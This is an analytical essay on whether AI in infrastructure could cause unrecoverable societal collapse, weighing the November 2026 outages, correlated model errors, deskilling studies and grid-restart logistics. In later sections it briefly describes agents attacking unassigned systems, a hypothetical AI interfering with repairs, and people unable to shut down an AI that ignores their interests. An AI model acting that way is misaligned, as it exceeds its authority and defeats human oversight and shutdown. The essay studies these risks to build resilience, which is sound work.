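Some people took a run of ordinary outages in November 2026 as a sign of something much worse. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* that AI appeared to be partly responsible for the country's infrastructure problems. He suggested that inexperienced people could be using it to write flawed software, that AI agents could be doing damage online, and that criminals and hostile states could be exploiting it. He ended the post by wondering whether every alien civilization goes through a phase of wrecking itself with language models.

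The companies and agencies involved gave more mundane explanations:

- **Microsoft Outlook, 12–13 November.** Email failed in more than 70 countries for almost 24 hours, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) blamed a hidden software defect that made servers freeze under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, and traffic from another Microsoft service, Teams, arrived during the busiest hours in North America.
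- **US air traffic, 13 November.** The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off nationwide at about 3:30 p.m., according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy pointed to a contractor's work on old technology at a remote site, as reported by Berger and Rose (2026), in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*. Gioino identifies one site under investigation as a radio station in Arkansas, where the contractor had been installing a new router.
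- **United Airlines, 16 November.** A system failure delayed departures for more than 90 minutes, according to ABC News' *1.5-hour-long system outage forces United Airlines to delay departing flights* (2026). United called it a technology problem unrelated to cybersecurity.
- **Chase and Apple, 16–17 November.** Chase, one of the largest US banks, blamed an internal software bug. Apple blamed a faulty internal update.

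None of these explanations involves AI. An earlier post, *What could possibly go wrong?* (Marcus, 2026), mentioned the ground stop alongside news that the FAA was introducing an AI flight-routing tool nationwide, but the timing is the only evidence of a connection. Its introduction is better evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI would spread slowly in dangerous settings. Marcus also cited a cyberattack that had reportedly put code for stealing card details on the websites of 178 organisations. The theft was broad, but it could succeed without disrupting the websites.

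AI may have contributed indirectly. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI tools now find so many software flaws that companies have to rush out fixes, which strains their systems (The Washington Post, *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once*, 2026). The cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth made a similar case in an interview with Thompson (*Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, 2026). This theory fits the Outlook defect, which arrived in a July software fix (ABC News, *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage*, 2026), better than it fits the ground stop, which followed work on network hardware.

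Coincidence is also plausible. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services, usually records slightly more than one large US outage a week, and it recorded four that week. If large outages happened independently at a rate of 1.1 a week, four or more would occur in the same week about once a year. Gioino also reports that outages in Downdetector's US and UK data have fallen since about 2022, excluding the pandemic years.

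The security technologist Bruce Schneier thought the outages shared a background but had no common trigger. In *We Get the Infrastructure We Pay For* (2026), he argued that companies under pressure for quick profits cut spare capacity and recoverability because both look wasteful until something goes wrong. If he is right, a society could lose much of its restart capacity even if AI played no part.

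All these outages were disruptions, the lowest level of the four-level scale. They caused great inconvenience, including more than 18,000 cancelled flights over three days, but people still had food, water and shelter. They are much better evidence that computer systems are fragile than that civilization could end.

### The case for collapse in four premises

A complete argument that AI in infrastructure could cause an unrecoverable collapse needs four premises:

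1. AI makes failures common to many sectors and regions.
2. The failures last longer than stored supplies.
3. People can no longer run or restart the services without AI.
4. No route back remains.

An argument for a collapse that people could eventually reverse does not need the premise "no route back". Nobody in the table above defends all four premises in this form, although Kasirzadeh comes close. Each premise also needs its own evidence because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, evidence for one step in such a pathway does not automatically support the others.

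### Failures that many sectors share

The evidence that AI systems share weaknesses is fairly good. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If the questions had four options and the wrong ones were equally tempting, the models would match by chance about 33 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A power company and a water company that bought AI from rival suppliers might therefore have less protection from shared errors than they expected.

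The study supports the claim that AI can make errors more alike, but it does not measure how far a failure would spread. Its errors were wrong answers to test questions, which are very different from shutting down a pump. Two utilities with the same model would still have different equipment, limits and staff, and a shared error would do harm only if the model had the authority to act on it at both.

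Attackers could also use AI to exploit software that many organisations share. In November 2026, researchers used AI to find a severe flaw in the programming language Java, which most of the largest US companies use. Perlroth told Thompson that AI had helped people find three times as many flaws as in the same period a year earlier, and that attackers had been exploiting a flaw for an average of seven days before a fix came out. But defenders benefit from the same discoveries, and a flaw they find first may never cause an outage.

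The premise about shared failures is plausible, but it only shows that a disruption could be widespread. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 was widespread, and the affected organizations recovered quickly.

### Failures that outlast supplies

None of the outages of November 2026 came close to exhausting the food, fuel or treated water that people need. A failure caused by software could last for weeks or months only if it damaged equipment, recurred after every repair, or affected systems that nobody knew how to restart.

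Software can damage equipment. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands that repeatedly connected it to the grid out of step. On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, reported in January 2026 that the attackers had corrupted the software in some control devices. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. Replacing a control device usually takes far less time than replacing a large transformer, so even this deliberately destructive attack is weak evidence that hacking could cause an outage of many months. It is also evidence about hacking in general, not specifically about AI.

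Software can be slow to recover even when the hardware is intact. Each time Microsoft restarted an Outlook server, the waiting traffic overwhelmed it again, according to ABC News. Grid operators face a similar problem when they reconnect customers after a long blackout. Microsoft's backlog helped stretch the outage to almost a day, far shorter than the premise about supplies requires.

That premise has the least support from recent evidence. The longest national energy crisis of 2026 is in Cuba, where the main causes are old power stations and a fuel shortage.

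### When AI and the grid need each other

AI depends on infrastructure because data centres need electricity, cooling water and telecommunications. Pendleton and colleagues warn that infrastructure now also depends on AI. In a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky called for stress tests of the infrastructure that supports AI, so that one failed component would not cause a systemwide outage.

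Mutual dependence prevents a restart only if each side needs the other to start. Today AI mostly seems to help with infrastructure without being essential to it. OpenMined's *moving fast doesnt have to break things* lists U.S. uses including dashboards for control systems, load management, and groups of AI agents that support human decisions. An operator who loses an AI dashboard can still read the original instruments, and a crew can still close a breaker by hand.

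A power company that came to need AI for a restart might or might not be stuck, depending on where the AI ran.

| Role of AI in the restart | Where it runs | Can engineers restart the grid? |
|---|---|---|
| Useful but optional | Anywhere | Yes, though perhaps more slowly |
| Essential | At the control centre, on a local generator | Yes, while the generator has fuel |
| Essential | In a data centre on another grid that has power | Yes, if the network connection works |
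| Essential | In a data centre on the failed grid | Only while the data centre has backup power |

In the last case, engineers would have a strict deadline. A data centre with the standard 12 hours of fuel would need 13 full refills to get through a seven-day restart, while many hospitals and phone companies also wanted fuel.

Reconnecting the data centre early would also be difficult. Under the 5 percent limit on each new block of customers, engineers would need 2,000 megawatts running (100 ÷ 0.05) before they could connect a 100-megawatt data centre as a single block. By then they would have finished much of the work they needed the AI for.

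A power company can avoid this circular dependence fairly easily by keeping a server on site with a copy of the model, and a generator with enough fuel to run it. Running one model for a control room takes far less electricity than running a data centre. A server with eight powerful AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, which a small diesel generator can supply. The company would need a supplier willing to let it keep a copy, and staff who test it with the internet disconnected. If the company relies on a model available only online, one broken cable could leave it without the AI even while the data centre has power.

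### Evidence on skill loss

People could also become dependent on AI by forgetting how to work without it. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, published in a Lancet journal) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

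The researchers compared colonoscopies that these doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

The study did not randomly assign patients or doctors, so AI may not have caused the whole fall. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have been less careful. Doctors may also have used AI for different kinds of patients. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25 percent of patients, a smaller share than before they started using it, so something besides lost skill may have changed.

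Randomised experiments provide stronger evidence about cause, but they concern how people learn a skill, not how experts lose one. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers largely removed the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill closest to what engineers need when a system fails.

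These studies support the claim that AI can weaken people's skills, and that the effect depends on how they use it. They provide much weaker support for the claim that utility workers would become *unable* to restart a service. The Polish doctors could still perform colonoscopies. Engineers who were a fifth worse at restarting a grid might take longer or make more failed attempts, but they would probably still succeed most of the time.

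Operators rarely perform a black start, so unlike doctors who perform colonoscopies, they have little everyday practice to lose. They rely instead on drills and an understanding of the grid. AI could erode that understanding without anyone noticing, because a blackout that would reveal the loss might not happen for twenty years.

Staff turnover could erode manual skills more than forgetting does. Suppose 5 percent of a company's operators leave each year, and the company trains none of their replacements to work without AI. After 10 years, about 60 percent of its operators would have manual training (0.95¹⁰), and after 20 years about 36 percent. This decline is slow and easy to measure from staff records, so a regulator could intervene long before the last trained operator retired. But a company that replaced whole teams with AI could lose the same skills in a year or two.

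### Faster repair and compulsory manual fallback

One reply to the argument about lost skills is that AI could speed up recovery. *Stable, secure, and scalable*, an article from the consulting firm McKinsey, describes a goal of "zero-touch recovery", in which computer systems fix common failures automatically and people step in only when conditions are new. AI might also help an inexperienced engineer diagnose a fault that only a retired colleague would have recognised. If several hundred substations failed at once, AI could sort through the alarms much faster than control room staff could.

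This reply is strong for everyday failures, which make up nearly all outages, but weaker for the rare ones that matter to an argument about collapse. If AI handles all the common failures, people will lose the practice they need for the rare ones, as Bainbridge warned about automation in general. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argued that AI systems designed for statistically predictable uncertainty struggle with cascading failures and crises outside their training assumptions. A blackout across several sectors could be the emergency for which both the AI and its operators were least prepared, and the AI could speed up repairs only if it still had electricity. General-purpose models may cope better with unfamiliar faults than the specialised systems that utilities have used so far, but only a realistic test could show this for a particular grid.

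Governments could also require companies to keep a way of working without AI. Sharma and Pursiainen recommended bounded autonomy, which means limiting what AI may do by itself. The yearly restoration training in the United States could include exercises with the AI switched off. If each control room operator spent four days a year on these exercises, they would take up less than 2 percent of the operator's roughly 220 working days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on essential services, expects that effective ways to improve resilience will often come from outside cybersecurity. The simplest fallback may involve no computers, such as a valve that staff can turn by hand.

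By Schneier's argument, companies might not run these exercises voluntarily, because training for an event that may never happen costs money every year and a competitor that skips it can charge less. A legal requirement would remove that advantage, but only if inspectors checked that the exercises were realistic.

Manual fallback has limits too. Software may adjust thousands of batteries and solar panels within a fraction of a second, which no group of people could do. People might instead run a smaller, simpler grid that served hospitals and waterworks first. Service would be much worse than normal, but it could be enough to meet basic needs.

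The premise that people cannot restart services without AI is therefore not yet established for any national grid. It could become true if companies removed manual controls, relied on remote models and stopped training people. This is the easiest of the four premises to test before a disaster, because an operator can switch off the AI during a drill and see whether the staff can still start a power station.

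### Whether a route back remains

If AI simply stopped working, a passive failure, people would still have the land and tools that make recovery plausible even after a much greater disaster. People also lived without AI until very recently, so most adults remember how to do so, and books still record it. The evidence that a passive failure would leave "no route back" is therefore very weak.

An AI system that interfered with repairs would be more dangerous because it could respond to what engineers do, whereas a broken transformer stays broken in the same way. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is strong evidence that agents can attack systems that nobody told them to attack. It is far weaker evidence that they could, for generations, stop people everywhere from disconnecting computers and working by hand. Anyone who argues that AI could cause collapse this way has to explain how it would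 keep its own electricity and hardware while the rest of society lost both.

Gradual disempowerment would prevent recovery in a different way, because people would still have infrastructure but would lose the power to decide how to use it. There is evidence for the early stages, such as companies handing more work to AI. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep the right to make decisions and the means to replace the AI. Nobody has shown that this loss of power would be permanent, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could show it in advance.

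### Breadth, restart capacity or irreversibility

Breadth is the weakest candidate for the threshold these arguments depend on. The CrowdStrike failure and the Outlook outage were both widespread, but neither was close to a collapse, so breadth isn't enough by itself. It matters mainly because a wider disruption leaves fewer unaffected places that can send help.

In arguments about cascades, a permanent loss would certainly be serious enough to serve as the threshold, but officials could not observe that it was permanent in the first weeks of a blackout. They could check restart capacity, including whether crews could work without AI, and that capacity strongly affects whether the loss will last. In the p(1 − Q) framework, evidence about how easily AI could cause a cascade mainly bears on p, while evidence about manual skills also bears on Q.

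Restart capacity is a poor threshold for disempowerment. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI might restart power stations perfectly after every fault, but people would have lost control of their institutions. How serious that loss was would depend on whether they could ever regain control. If most people could still meet their basic needs, this would not be a collapse as defined here, although it could still be an existential catastrophe.

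Roughly, arguments about cascades depend on restart capacity and arguments about disempowerment depend on irreversibility, but each of these claims needs a correction.

### Long outages with restart capacity intact

A long enough outage could cause a collapse even if engineers never lost the ability to restart the grid. Suppose each restart takes two days, and attackers using AI shut the grid down again an hour later. People would have electricity about 2 percent of the time. The engineers would have the equipment, fuel and skill they needed, and could go on restarting the grid for months while most people ran short of water and food. A government might also keep a working grid switched off for months because it feared that hidden software would destroy the generators.

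Defenders of the restart threshold could answer that a two-day restart that gives only an hour of power is not a real restart. That is a fair reply to the case of the attackers, but it doesn't address the government that chooses to wait. Defining "restart capacity" to include every reason for a long outage would also make the claim true by definition.

A better threshold compares two lengths of time. T is the time until people have reliable service again, and S is how long they can meet their basic needs without it, using stored supplies, outside help and substitutes. A collapse becomes a danger when T is greater than S. The following cases are invented.

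| Case | T | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged grid, trained crews | 1 day | 2 weeks | Disruption |
| Undamaged grid, repeated attacks | 18 months | 2 months | Basic needs unmet for 16 months |
| Hundreds of transformers destroyed | 2 years | 2 months | Basic needs unmet for 22 months |
| Same damage, but with local wells, farms and solar power | 2 years | No limit | Long outage without collapse |
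| Nobody can restart the grid or replace its services | Never | 2 months | Collapse, possibly permanent |

Losing restart capacity is the most extreme way to increase T, but not the only one. An argument about AI and cascades therefore has to show that AI would make T exceed S, by lengthening the outage, reducing what people can do in the meantime, or both. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns how failures start or how people's skills change, and very little of it measures T or S.

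Restart capacity also matters for disempowerment. If people can run the power, water and payment systems themselves, they can threaten to switch the AI off and survive doing so. If they can't, shutting down an AI that ignores their interests might cut off their water, so they might reasonably leave it running. A society could then lose control permanently without a single blackout, because it had become too dependent on AI to risk one. Drills in running these systems without AI would help guard against both this and cascading failures, but they would not protect people from a government or company that no longer needed their consent.
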